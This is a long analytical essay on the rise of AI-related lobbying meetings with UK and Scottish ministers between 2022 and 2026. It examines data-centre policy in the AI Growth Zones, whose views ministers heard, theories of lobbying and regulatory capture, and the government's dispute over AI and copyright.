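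If ministers held about as many meetings in 2025, the 500 AI engagements would be around 7 per cent of them. That share is probably too high, because it compares engagements with meetings. If each meeting had about three attendees, as at the science and business departments, there would be more than 20,000 engagements a year and AI's share would be nearer 2 per cent. By either measure, AI was a very small part of ministers' recorded business in 2022 and still a fairly small part in 2025.

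Between March 2018 and September 2024, Transparency International UK found 7,009 climate-related engagements in Scotland and 14,300 with the UK Government, a combined average of more than 3,200 a year. AI's total for 2025 was less than a sixth of that average. The comparison is imperfect because the charity may have tagged the two subjects differently, and its Scottish climate data also include special advisers. Still, it suggests that AI was catching up with older subjects rather than overtaking them.

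Other published counts of technology lobbying are not comparable with the charity's. In January 2026 the Guardian reported 639 meetings between technology companies and ministers over two years. The Guardian counted meetings by who the visitor was, while the charity counted them by what was discussed. Narayan's meeting with Meta about online safety in December 2025 fits only the Guardian's category, and Universal Music's meeting about AI and copyright fits only the charity's. Because of this difference and the Guardian's two-year period, the Guardian's 639 meetings and the charity's 500 do not show that most technology meetings concern AI.

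The American campaign group Public Citizen found that more than a quarter of US federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. This figure counts lobbyists rather than meetings, so someone who raised AI once counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. American lobbyists also have to report work aimed at Congress, whereas the UK returns don't cover meetings with backbench MPs. The figure shows that AI has become a common subject for lobbyists in Washington too, but it can't be used to compare how much British ministers and American officials hear about AI.

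### Changes in how departments describe meetings

Part of the rise could come from better records, though not from a new column on the form. Cabinet Office (2022) used the same four columns as departments used in 2025: minister, date, visitor and purpose.

Departments also don't seem to have started writing fuller descriptions, since the average entry grew shorter between 2024 and late 2025. For the earlier years, Transparency International UK judged more broadly that the quality of descriptions had not materially changed since a late-2021 report by the Committee on Standards in Public Life. The charity made this judgement to criticise the government, but it also supports the charity's own growth figure.

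Officials may still have begun to write "AI" where they would once have written "technology" or "digital", especially once ministers wanted to be seen working on AI. The January 2025 guidance also asks departments to name the policy area a meeting affects, which could encourage them to be more specific.

Narayan's stock phrase appears in 19 entries, a quarter of the science department's AI-related entries in late 2025, which gives a rough idea of how much relabelling could have added to the count. If relabelling accounted for a quarter of the charity's 2025 total, the number without it would be about 375, still nearly nine times the 2022 figure. Counting the descriptions that mention "tech" or "digital" in both years would be a better test. If those descriptions became rarer as mentions of AI became more common, relabelling would explain more of the rise.

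### A new department and a new government

The government set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, and its first published returns cover April to June of that year. Before then, AI policy was divided between the old business department and the culture department. DSIT could not have created the rise just by taking over their meetings, because the charity's data cover all departments in both years. It could have contributed by giving AI more ministerial time.

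The returns suggest that it did. Narayan, the department's minister for AI, had 62 AI-related entries in the last three months of 2025, more than the 42 engagements the charity found for all UK ministers, Scottish ministers and MSPs in the whole of 2022. A minister for AI will spend much of the week talking about it, and companies that might once have met a general technology minister now have an obvious person to ask for.

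Ministers were also holding more meetings of other kinds. According to Spotlight on Corruption, ministers at the old business department held about 31 meetings a week between 2019 and its closure in February 2023. Ministers at the three departments set up that month together held about 52 a week up to June 2024. The comparison overstates the increase, because the new departments also took over trade and digital policy from elsewhere. Still, having more ministers in these fields could have made it easier for outside groups to get meetings.

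Labour took office in July 2024. From July to September, the science department's ministers and senior officials held 295 meetings, compared with an average of about 187 a quarter under the Conservatives. At the business department, meetings fell from an average of more than 430 a quarter to 311. The change of government may therefore have increased the number of AI meetings, since the science department handles so many of them, but it did not bring a general rise in meetings.

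*Labour ministers met fossil fuel lobbyists 500 times*, a news analysis reposted by e-mc2.gr, reports that fossil fuel lobbyists attended 48 per cent more ministerial meetings in Labour's first year than in 2023. If the change of government increased AI meetings by the same proportion, it would account for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining increase, about eightfold, would need another explanation.

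### AI after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so for almost all of the charity's base year, most companies, unions and ministers had not yet used a modern AI chatbot. In 2022 AI mainly concerned researchers, technology firms and a few officials. By 2025 it affected the plans of banks, schools, broadcasters and engineering firms, which gave them reason to raise it with government.

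The late 2025 entries show this spread. The engineering company AECOM met Narayan about AI in engineering, Sky UK discussed its use of AI, and ClassDojo, which makes software for schools, discussed AI in the classroom. In the business department, Amazon brought up AI investment with Kate Dearden, the employment minister, at a meeting mostly about other things. Cabinet Office (2025) recorded an April meeting between the senior minister Pat McFadden and Palantir on how AI could increase productivity.

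Some new subjects also produced many meetings by themselves. Whiffen found that ministers held 16 meetings about AI and copyright in Labour's first six months, with music companies such as Warner and technology companies such as Google and OpenAI. That is more than a third of the number of engagements the charity counted on every aspect of AI in all of 2022. The copyright dispute also helps to explain why the culture department is one of the four where AI meetings are concentrated, along with the science and business departments and the Treasury.

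The growth looks especially dramatic because it started from a low base. The eleven-fold figure reflects both how little recorded discussion of AI there was in 2022 and how much there was in 2025. Any subject that goes from obscure to ordinary will show a large multiple, and a count that began in 2023 would probably show a smaller one. The increase of about 458 engagements is still real, and it matters to anyone who wants to know how ministers spend their time.

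### Who asked for the meetings

The charity describes the whole rise as growth in lobbying, which suggests that companies asked for the meetings. But the UK returns do not record who requested a meeting, and some entries suggest that the request came from ministers.

Narayan had 16 AI-related entries between 7 and 10 October 2025, about a quarter of his total for the three months. They include meetings with Stanford University, UC Berkeley, and several chip and software companies from the San Francisco area, as well as a breakfast with British founders. This looks like an official trip to California to attract investment and learn about the technology. The people he met could still have lobbied him, but his travel plans would explain the burst of meetings.

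Other entries describe the government's aims more than the visitor's. Ian Murray, another minister in the department, met the Canadian research institute Mila to strengthen the UK's relationship with a leading AI centre. Vallance met universities to gather views for a government strategy. Liz Lloyd, the minister who handles cyber security, was due to tell Palo Alto Networks about the department's work on AI security when they met. The charity would be right to count these meetings as AI-related, but they are poor evidence that outside pressure has grown.

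CoreWeave appears three times in the science department's return for the quarter, under two ministers. The chip company Cerebras, the AI search company Perplexity and the Japanese investor SoftBank each appear twice. These repeat meetings may be a sign of the companies' persistence, but the descriptions are too short to show whether a company came back because it wanted something or because the minister asked it to.

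Scottish records are more useful here because, according to The Ferret, an investigative news outlet, organisations must log the meetings they instigated but not those to which politicians invited them. If AI-related entries on the Scottish register rose as steeply as those at Westminster, ministers' invitations could not be the main reason for the growth in Scotland. A yearly breakdown of the charity's 103 Scottish meetings would give a first answer, although there may be too few from 2022 to calculate a precise growth rate.

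Meetings in Westminster most likely increased because both companies and ministers wanted them. ChatGPT and the products that followed gave companies more to ask for, while governments of both parties had decided that AI mattered to economic growth and sought out the people who build it. Because there had been few AI-related meetings before, the increase was a very large multiple. Minutes and invitations for a sample of the 2025 meetings would show how many began with a company's request, and anyone can already ask departments for the minutes through Open Access.

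## Whose views ministers hear

In Scotland, meetings that promoted AI outnumbered meetings about its risks by seven to one. Transparency International UK reviewed the 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish ministers and MSPs that lobbyists had reported since 2022. In 63 per cent of them, about 65, lobbyists argued for greater use of AI or for more supporting infrastructure, such as data centres. They discussed the risks in only 9 per cent, about nine meetings. The other 29 or so were neutral.

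The charity's own evidence for its third premise, that the views politicians hear are lopsided, covers only Scotland. For Westminster, it cites Spotlight on Corruption's research on data centres, which measured who attended meetings but not what they argued.

### Sorting the Scottish meetings by stance

The Scottish split depends on how the charity judged each meeting's stance, and some meetings would be hard to judge. For example, a company might tell the health secretary that its software can read hospital scans faster, then explain how doctors would catch its mistakes. It would be arguing for more AI and also discussing a risk. Lobbyists write the Scottish register entries themselves, so the entry might leave out the discussion of mistakes.

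The imbalance would remain even if the charity had misclassified many of the meetings. If all 29 neutral meetings had really been about risks, there would have been 38 meetings about risks and 65 in favour. If the neutral meetings were classified correctly, the two sides would be equal only if 28 of the 65 had really been about risks.

A meeting in favour of AI was not necessarily with the AI industry. The 65 would include a meeting with a university seeking money for an AI laboratory, or with a patients' charity that wanted quicker diagnoses. The figures are good evidence of which arguments politicians heard in recorded meetings, but weaker evidence of whose interests those arguments served.

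The register also omits residents who, unpaid, speak to an MSP about a data centre planned near their homes, because the Lobbying (Scotland) Act 2016 covers only paid lobbying. Nor does it record developers' conversations with agency staff. Dobson (2026), in *A Scottish Government agency held talks with developers*, reports that the government's international arm asked developers to keep talks about AI data centres private, even before a secrecy agreement was signed.

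### Who met UK ministers about data centres

Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) examined access to ministers and the most senior officials between July 2024 and June 2026, when the UK Government created its AI Growth Zones. The group sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies over 12 months, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026). It also searched the published returns of 11 departments.

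*Zoned Out* reports that 84 per cent of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Transparency International UK quotes another finding from the same research, that 79 per cent of the organisations lobbying on data centres were businesses. The first figure is a share of meetings and includes trade associations, while the second is a share of organisations and excludes them.

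Counting meetings can give a very different result from counting organisations. If a minister saw nine companies one at a time and then six charities together, companies would account for nine of the ten meetings but only nine of the 15 organisations.

The 79 per cent also counts some companies more than once. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a blog post by someone who advised on the research, gives the exact share as 79.3 per cent and says ministers met 137 businesses, which made 242 appearances in total. 137 is not 79.3 per cent of any whole number of organisations, but 242 is 79.3 per cent of 305, so the group evidently counted every appearance. On the same basis, think tanks and research institutions made about 11 appearances and academics about nine. Ministers had one meeting with a trade union.

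Ministers met just two community groups, both after the government had decided to designate the groups' areas. The Chapelhall Community Development Group, from Lanarkshire, met Liz Kendall on 29 January 2026, the day the government announced the Lanarkshire zone. The group could still have asked for changes to how the zone would work, but it was too late to argue about whether Lanarkshire should have one.

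The research institutes and the Trades Union Congress also met ministers late, on 9 January 2025, two working days before the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed the zones. EuropeanPowell recounts that in the three months before the government set out its detailed plans for the zones in November 2025, all 30 outside organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses. Permanent secretaries and directors general held 95 per cent of their meetings on data centres with businesses and the rest with regulators.

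Councils also had little contact with ministers. Spotlight on Corruption found only one meeting between ministers or top officials and local authorities before the government designated those authorities' areas. Some councils had at least put a case in writing when they applied for zones, but a council that wants to win has little reason to dwell on water shortages in its application.

The group believes that many more business meetings went unrecorded, largely because a special adviser, Jade Leung, led the policy. If so, the published shares understate how much businesses dominated. Vague descriptions could instead make the shares overstate it, since an "introductory meeting" with a conservation charity might have covered data centres without this appearing in the return. But one or two such meetings would barely change the percentages.

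### The missing environmental groups

*Zoned Out* found no meetings on the subject between environmental organisations and ministers, permanent secretaries or directors general. A single counterexample would disprove this finding, but the government has not publicly produced one.

In July 2026 the left-wing outlet Novara Media asked the science department, now defunct, whether it had engaged with environmental organisations while creating the zones. *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) reports that the department said it had, through channels including correspondence and conferences, but refused to be quoted. It told Novara to file a freedom of information request for a formal list. Novara filed two, and the department refused both, saying that checking whether it held the information would take more than the 24 hours of work the law allows.

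A refusal on cost doesn't show that the list was empty, and the transparency returns can't settle the question because departments don't have to list letters or conversations at conferences. Novara therefore asked 20 large environmental organisations directly. Nine replied, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and the Rivers Trust, and all nine said the government had not consulted them while it was writing the policy. The other 11 might have answered differently, but officials making a serious effort to hear environmental objections would probably have approached at least one of the four named here.

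Transparency International UK has warned against reading too much into a group's absence from the record. When it found no mention of Fair Game, a group that supported a bill to regulate football, it noted that Fair Game might have attended a roundtable without being named, or met officials whose meetings are not published. A green group could likewise have discussed data centres with ministers or officials without appearing in the record, but the replies to Novara make that less likely, because the groups would remember such meetings.

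The government's advisory bodies had the same gap. The AI Energy Council, which the government set up in April 2025 to consider how clean energy could power AI, includes Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services but no environmental group. Its working group on sustainability had met once by July 2026. Smoke lists those invited as technology and data-centre companies, an asset manager, energy companies and universities. The universities may have raised environmental concerns, but nobody at the meeting had the job of doing so.

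### Business and child safety

Earlier research found similar patterns outside data centres. In 2025, Spotlight on Corruption examined six departments responsible for most economic decisions. At the business department, corporate interests had 92 per cent of the access and civil society groups had 2 per cent.

That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a business department exists largely to deal with businesses. The 2 per cent is more informative, since the department is also responsible for employment rights and consumer protection. Unions and consumer groups know things about these subjects that employers and retailers may not volunteer.

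The Guardian's January 2026 investigation counted 639 meetings between technology companies and ministers, and found that the companies had far more access than child-safety groups. The two sides disagree directly, since child-safety groups want rules that the companies would have to pay for and obey. But there are many more technology companies than child-safety groups, and the companies came to discuss investment, tax and government contracts as well as online safety. A fairer comparison would include only the meetings about online safety and show whether ministers heard both sides before each decision.

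### Scotland's dispute over hyperscale data centres

The argument over who gets heard is most heated in Scotland, where developers have proposed up to 23 hyperscale data centres, the very large kind used for AI, according to Transparency International UK. The Scottish Greens' *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland* counts 24, which could together use up to 6,000 megawatts, more than one and a half times Scotland's present peak demand. They would use that much only if all were built and ran at full power, and the party itself calls the applications speculative.

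Scottish rules now set the threshold for special scrutiny at 50MW. A data centre drawing 50MW around the clock would use far more electricity than 100,000 homes.

Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), a letter to Scotland's public finance minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, raises concerns about the effect on Scotland's legally binding carbon budgets, the cost of upgrading the grid, water use, and pollutants such as exhaust gases and refrigerants. The coalition of more than 70 organisations also complains that voters have had no say, because data centres did not feature in the parties' manifestos at the recent Scottish election. It wants a formal public consultation that would ask why Scotland needs such large data centres at all.

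The industry's supporters say Scotland could miss an opportunity. *Scotland must choose*, an opinion piece in Digitalisation World, argues that counting only the jobs inside a data centre misses the work it creates for suppliers, and that big technology companies would bring research and venture capital. An article in Project Scotland (2026) points out that waste heat from data centres can warm homes and public buildings, and cites a new industry charter that covers renewable energy, water and community benefits. The law firm CMS warns that some investors may go elsewhere if the rules stay uncertain.

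The independent evidence on energy partly supports both sides. Callum MacIver of the UK Energy Research Centre told a committee of MSPs in September that adding demand quickly would probably make climate targets harder to meet, because the system would burn more fossil fuel. But he said data centres "in the most sensible places" could use renewable power that the grid currently can't carry to other users, according to UKERC (2026). The effect of data centres therefore depends heavily on where developers build them, which is a question for national planning as well as for each council.

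The Scottish Government has moved partway towards the objectors' position. In July 2026 the governing Scottish National Party voted to freeze all new data centres, which could stall the Lanarkshire zone, according to *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI* (Stan, 2026). In August the government told councils to notify it of every new application. On 16 September it made an environmental impact assessment compulsory for new data centres above 50MW (Scottish Government, *Direction for new data centres*, 2026). Goodlad said ministers had to balance jobs and economic interests against energy and climate goals and the effect on local communities.

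The same day, the Scottish Parliament voted to support a pause on planning decisions until the government had published national guidance. *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next* (Jones, 2026) describes how the author's charity, Action to Protect Rural Scotland, had been asking for a pause since December 2025. In the week before the vote, 508 of its supporters emailed their MSPs to ask for compulsory assessments. The lobbying register doesn't cover emails, so these would not appear among the charity's 103 meetings. On the evening of the vote, residents also spoke at a planning hearing on a proposed data centre in Larbert, which filled a sports hall.

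The pause is weaker than it sounds. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wrote on 29 September that the pause seemed to rely on voluntary agreements between developers and councils, and that a decision on the Larbert application was due within days. The coalition also asked for written confirmation that compulsory assessments would apply to existing applications. The minister had told MSPs that they would, but the direction mentions only new applications.

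The Labour MP Arthur (2026) writes in *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* that the guidance is due by the end of 2026 and should define a "green data centre". That definition may matter a great deal, and Dobson (2026) reported in August, in *What makes a data centre 'green'*, that one major developer had already lobbied for its own. In early December a committee of MSPs sent its initial findings to ministers for them to take into account, according to Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres*.

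### What balance would require

Both campaign groups complain that access is unbalanced. A reasonable definition of balanced access is that nobody with a relevant case is at an unfair disadvantage in putting it to decision-makers. People who accept this definition can still disagree about how to tell when a disadvantage is unfair.

One answer is that ministers should hold roughly equal numbers of meetings for and against. The Scottish record fails this test badly, at 65 to nine. But equal numbers only make sense if an issue has two sides of similar size, and issues in AI policy rarely do. Record companies and AI developers, for example, are both businesses, but they want opposite things from copyright law. Lobbyists could also game the test by splitting one organisation into three. To match the 242 business appearances in *Zoned Out*, ministers would have had to hear from critics of data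 centres about ten times a month for two years, and the critics would have run out of new points long before the end.

Another answer is to share out access in proportion to the number of people affected. This has democratic appeal, and by this measure a single meeting with the Trades Union Congress, whose unions represent millions of workers, looks meagre. But it would give the residents of Chapelhall hardly any access, even though they have the most to lose, because almost everyone in Britain uses data centres and only a few thousand people live beside any one of them. The government could give more weight to people who stand to lose more, but it would then need an agreed estimate of the harm, which is itself in dispute.

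The better test is whether ministers heard every relevant argument, from someone able to make it well, before they decided. This fits the charity's own concern that ministers who hear one side will misunderstand the risks. A minister who listens carefully to one good hydrologist may understand the strain on a river better than one who sits through ten meetings with protesters. Nine Scottish meetings about risk could therefore be enough if they came early and covered the main dangers. A breakdown by subject and date would help show whether they did.

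AI Growth Zones do badly by this standard, at least on the recorded evidence. Ministers met community groups after the decision and unions two working days before the plan was published. There is no record of them meeting environmental groups.

The test requires somebody to judge which arguments are relevant, and ministers are tempted to find that the awkward ones are not. They can also satisfy it on paper with a short call the day before an announcement. A company that sees ministers every few months can answer each objection as it arises, while a critic who gets one meeting never learns what the company said in reply. A fair hearing therefore has to include some chance to respond, and that depends partly on the number of meetings.

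Transparency International UK wants communities and workers to have a voice alongside industry, and Spotlight on Corruption asks for "equitable access", including meetings with public-interest groups. Neither group demands equal numbers. Their requests are closer to asking ministers to hear every argument than to asking for a quota, even though the statistics that support them are mostly counts.

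### The case for meeting mostly businesses

A minister could defend holding many meetings with companies. The UK Government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* calls data centres in Britain essential for protecting sensitive data and withstanding shocks from abroad. A government that believes this needs companies to build them, and only the builders know how much power a site requires, when the chips will arrive and what would make them choose Britain over Norway. They won't discuss these things in front of rivals, so ministers have to see them separately, which alone would produce a lot of meetings.

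The case against data centres is different because arguments about emissions or water are mostly public, apply to many sites at once, and can be made in writing by campaigners. A minister can learn them from a good report without also hearing them from 137 organisations.

Critics also have channels that an analysis of ministers' meetings alone would miss, such as public consultations, planning inquiries and Parliament. Companies use these channels less, and Scotland shows that they can work. Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee starts hyperscale data centre scrutiny* reports that Holyrood's Climate Action Committee took evidence from environmental organisations and campaign groups. Most of the witnesses listed for a later session in Scottish Parliament TV's *Climate Action Committee* (2026) were academics and specialists in heat networks. Winskel and MacIver submitted written evidence,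 *Consultation Response* (2026), to the inquiry, which the committee shared with a second committee.

This defence explains why the 84 per cent is not scandalous in itself, and why a target for the share of business meetings would be a poor idea. But it assumes that the facts companies bring are reliable and that the other channels are open before the decision is made.

In September 2025 the government promised 5,000 jobs from the AI growth zone in the North East of England. EuropeanPowell reports that the science department later acknowledged that this estimate came from the developer, and that the department had reused it for South Wales and scaled it down to promise 3,400 jobs in Lanarkshire. A minister said that the North East's 1,600 direct jobs would include 1,200 in construction, which leaves 400 for running ten data centres. The 5,000 total presumably includes work for suppliers,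 and the developer may have made its estimate in good faith, but somebody without a stake in the project should have checked it before the government used it for three zones.

According to Spotlight on Corruption, the government has held no national consultation on AI Growth Zones or on AI data centres generally, and no independent consultation in the places it chose. Germany, Canada and Ireland all consulted the public on their national strategies. In Britain, developers did much of the local consultation themselves. One developer, Vantage, asked Bridgend residents why they thought data centres were important to Wales, which left little room for residents to disagree.

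The government responded to *Zoned Out* partly by saying that it meets companies to secure benefits for local people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, a spokesperson added that councils consider community benefits for most proposed data centres through local planning, and that a measure lets councils hosting data centres in English zones keep all the extra business rates, the tax on commercial property.

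Planning hearings are a real safeguard, but a planning committee only decides whether a particular building should go on a particular site. It can't decide how many data centres Britain should have, or whether homes or data centres should get grid connections first. Those are national choices, and by the time a resident of Chapelhall can object to a building, ministers have already announced the zone around it. The tax measure benefits councils but doesn't give anyone a hearing.

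The government also announced a "data centre covenant" in its autumn 2026 Budget to protect communities and the environment as data centres spread. The covenant may turn out to be a good one, but ministers announced it more than a year and a half after adopting the zones policy, when they had already chosen five areas.

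## Whether access changes decisions

Businesses dominated ministers' recorded meetings about data centres, but this skews policy only if meetings change what ministers do. Transparency International UK argues that they probably do, but its count of meetings can't test this fourth premise. Economists and political scientists have studied the question for more than fifty years, mostly in the United States, and they still disagree about what lobbyists achieve in meetings.

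### Theories of lobbying

One theory treats lobbying as an exchange of favours. *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) models a government that wants both political contributions and a contented public. Each organised industry offers contributions that rise with the tariff protection it gets, and the government chooses the tariffs that suit it best overall. Organised industries end up with more protection than unorganised ones. If lobbying works this way, ministers give meetings to people who have something to offer, which for a technology company in Britain might be an investment announcement or the prospect of a job.

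Spotlight on Corruption found that the business groups that gave a department the most hospitality also got the most meetings with its ministers and senior officials. But the hospitality may not have led to the meetings, because a large trade body will host more dinners than a small one and also have more business with government.

Lobbyists can also persuade, because they know things that ministers don't. Suppose a developer tells an energy minister that it will build in Scotland only if it gets a discount on electricity. She can't see the developer's accounts, and if the developer would make the same claim whether or not it was true, she learns nothing from it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a listener can learn more from an expert the closer their interests are. A minister who wants reliable information should therefore meet people who broadly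 share her aims, or hear rivals who will expose each other's exaggerations. Lobbyists should concentrate on ministers who are still undecided.

Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explained this by treating lobbying as free labour. A politician has several aims and too little time, so working on one leaves less time for the others. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence reduces the work the politician must do to pursue one of those aims. Suppose an official has 40 hours a week to divide between data centres and river pollution. If a developer does ten hours of her data-centre work, she can get more done on data centres without caring about them any more than before. Her work on river pollution will get similar help only if an environmental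 group can afford to provide it.

Hall and Deardorff wrote about the US Congress, but British ministers and officials are short of time too. Their theory predicts that AI companies will mostly meet ministers who already favour AI, and that those meetings can affect policy without changing anyone's mind.

Capture theory is more about results than methods. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. His explanation was that a few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule while everyone else loses a little. A policy worth £100 million a year to one company would cost each of Britain's roughly 28 million households less than £4, and hardly anyone would write to their MP about so small a sum. The firms with the most at stake should therefore appear most often in ministers'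 diaries.

Later scholars thought researchers had become too quick to diagnose capture whenever an industry benefited from a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2013) proposed a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to cause it. Meeting records help only with the third requirement, and only partly, because they show contact but not intent.

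### What studies of business influence have found

Being a donor seems to help people get meetings in the United States. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest that they were local constituents. Senior staff and members of Congress made themselves available three to four times as often when told the attendees were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

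Evidence about decisions is more mixed. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years. Policy did not change on most of them, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Wealthy organisations often had wealthy opponents. Existing policy also often reflected earlier wins by the better-resourced side, so a powerful lobby could get its way just by preventing change.

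Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) found more influence on the detailed rules that American agencies write. The study compared drafts of more than 30 rules with the final versions and with almost 1,700 public comments. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but not as other commenters wanted.

In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall examined 70 proposed EU laws and found that business lobbyists got less of what they wanted than citizens' groups did. Many of the proposals would have tightened regulation, and businesses were trying to keep the existing rules.

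Business seems to have the most influence on technical matters that few other people follow, and less where its opponents are organised and the press is interested. If this holds in Britain, AI companies should have had more influence over a discount on grid charges than over copyright, a dispute that pop stars joined.

### The 2026 study of capture by AI companies

Research on AI companies is newer. Birhane, Angius and colleagues set out to list the ways in which large AI companies shape the rules that govern them in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a peer-reviewed paper presented in June 2026. The team came from Trinity College Dublin, the University of Edinburgh and other institutions. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation, and combined their findings with earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies.

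They arrived at 27 "mechanisms" in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to companies or own shares in them
- market influence, such as recruiting small firms to oppose a rule
- elusion of law, from stretching the meaning of a statute to bribery
- influence over public debate and research, such as funding academics or playing down risks

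The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 from stories that researchers had already shared with one another, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common justification for weaker rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

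Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-picked articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, or about two of 75. The difference shows how much the results depend on which stories the researchers read. Reuters may also underreport lobbying, because a summit speech is easier to cover than a private call.

Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. This is a normal way to handle difficult material, but a different team might well have reached a different total using the same list.

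The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it doesn't measure whether they succeed. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs and that their results do not show what causes regulatory outcomes. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers likewise cautions that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempted capture and citizens' loss of power. Yet Birhane and colleagues also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion is stronger than a count of tactics can support, because the count would include one instance of lobbying whether a minister granted or refused a company's request.

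### AI Growth Zones and the electricity discount

O'Malley's *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?* traces the zones to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. After the plan appeared in January 2025, ministers invited councils and industry to express interest between 10 and 28 February, and formal applications opened on 30 April (UK Government, *AI Growth Zones*, 2025).

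On 13 November 2025 the UK Government published the detailed package. It gave the zones priority for grid connections, help with planning, and cheaper electricity from April 2027, subject to legislation. The discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England.

A 500 MW data centre running at full load all year would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours, so the Scottish discount would save it about £105 million. The government estimates that a site of that size would save up to £80 million a year. The two figures agree if the site draws about three-quarters of its maximum power on average.

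The official reason is that data centres in these places would save money for the whole electricity system. Scotland's wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south. The system operator then pays some of them to switch off and pays power stations elsewhere to make up the difference. A data centre near the wind farms could use the power instead. The government says it will pass the savings to the data centres at no extra cost to other billpayers.

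This argument is reasonable, and MacIver, the energy researcher, made a version of it to MSPs. But the promise about other billpayers depends on what developers would have done without the discount. If a company would have built in Lanarkshire anyway, the savings would have come without the discount, and the government could have used them to lower everyone's bills. Only the company knows whether it needed the discount, and it has a strong incentive to tell ministers that it did.

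In the three months before the announcement, every outside organisation that ministers met about AI infrastructure was a business. The published entries are too short to show whether any of them asked for cheaper electricity, suggested a figure, or said they would otherwise build abroad. Developers may have persuaded ministers that power prices were the obstacle, provided calculations for officials who already thought so, or only learned of a discount that energy officials had designed on their own.

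In a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan gave a broader motive, saying Britain should be "an AI maker, rather than an AI taker". A minister who believes that may accept a generous discount without being lobbied. To show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to establish, among other things, that the discount was worth more than the savings it was meant to share. The government's review, scheduled for 2030, could settle that point if it compares the discount with the savings.

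Opponents of the discount had little chance to argue against it beforehand. Ten months after the announcement, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland was still asking the Scottish Government to consult the public on whether anyone should subsidise data centres' electricity and who should pay for the grid upgrades the centres need.

There is better evidence that developers influenced the government's case for the zones. Ministers promised 5,000 jobs in the North East, a figure that came from a developer's estimate. Foxglove (2026), which published some of the underlying documents, objected that the claims came from sources with "clear financial interests in having new data centres built". Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests that ministers should have discounted such an estimate or checked it. But ministers may have used the figure to sell a decision they had already taken, in which case it mainly affected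 how they presented the decision to the public.

### AI and copyright

AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and want to do so without negotiating a licence for every work. Record companies, publishers and artists want the right to refuse or to charge.

Both sides took part in the 16 meetings on AI and copyright that ministers held in Labour's first six months. Democracy for Sale's article *Revealed* reports that the Startup Coalition, an industry group partly funded by large technology companies, lobbied for an exemption from copyright law and also met ministers.

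On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options. It preferred to let developers train on copyright works unless the owner had opted out, and to add rules on transparency. The other options were to leave the law alone, require licences in every case, or create a broad exception with no opt-out.

The preferred option gave developers most of what they wanted, even though Warner and other music companies had already put their case to ministers. Access was therefore not enough for the music companies to win the argument. It may have helped them get a smaller concession, such as the opt-out, but the published record doesn't show this.

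The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses. Most came from the creative industries, and many used template letters. Peers and MPs took up the issue as a data bill went through Parliament. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required the government to report on copyright and AI. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the plan's critics, as Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons committee on culture and media, recalled in *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), from ALCS, which collects royalties for writers.

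On 18 March 2026 the government backed down on its opt-out plan. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the plan was "no longer the government's preferred way forward" because of strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' rules. Some people in the AI and research sectors had also disliked the plan because they thought it stricter than the rules elsewhere.

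The government did not adopt the creative industries' position either. It left the law unchanged and promised more work. On 27 August 2026 it answered a petition by Edward Phelan that asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. In the reply, printed with Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it was still considering what role transparency should play and would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable.

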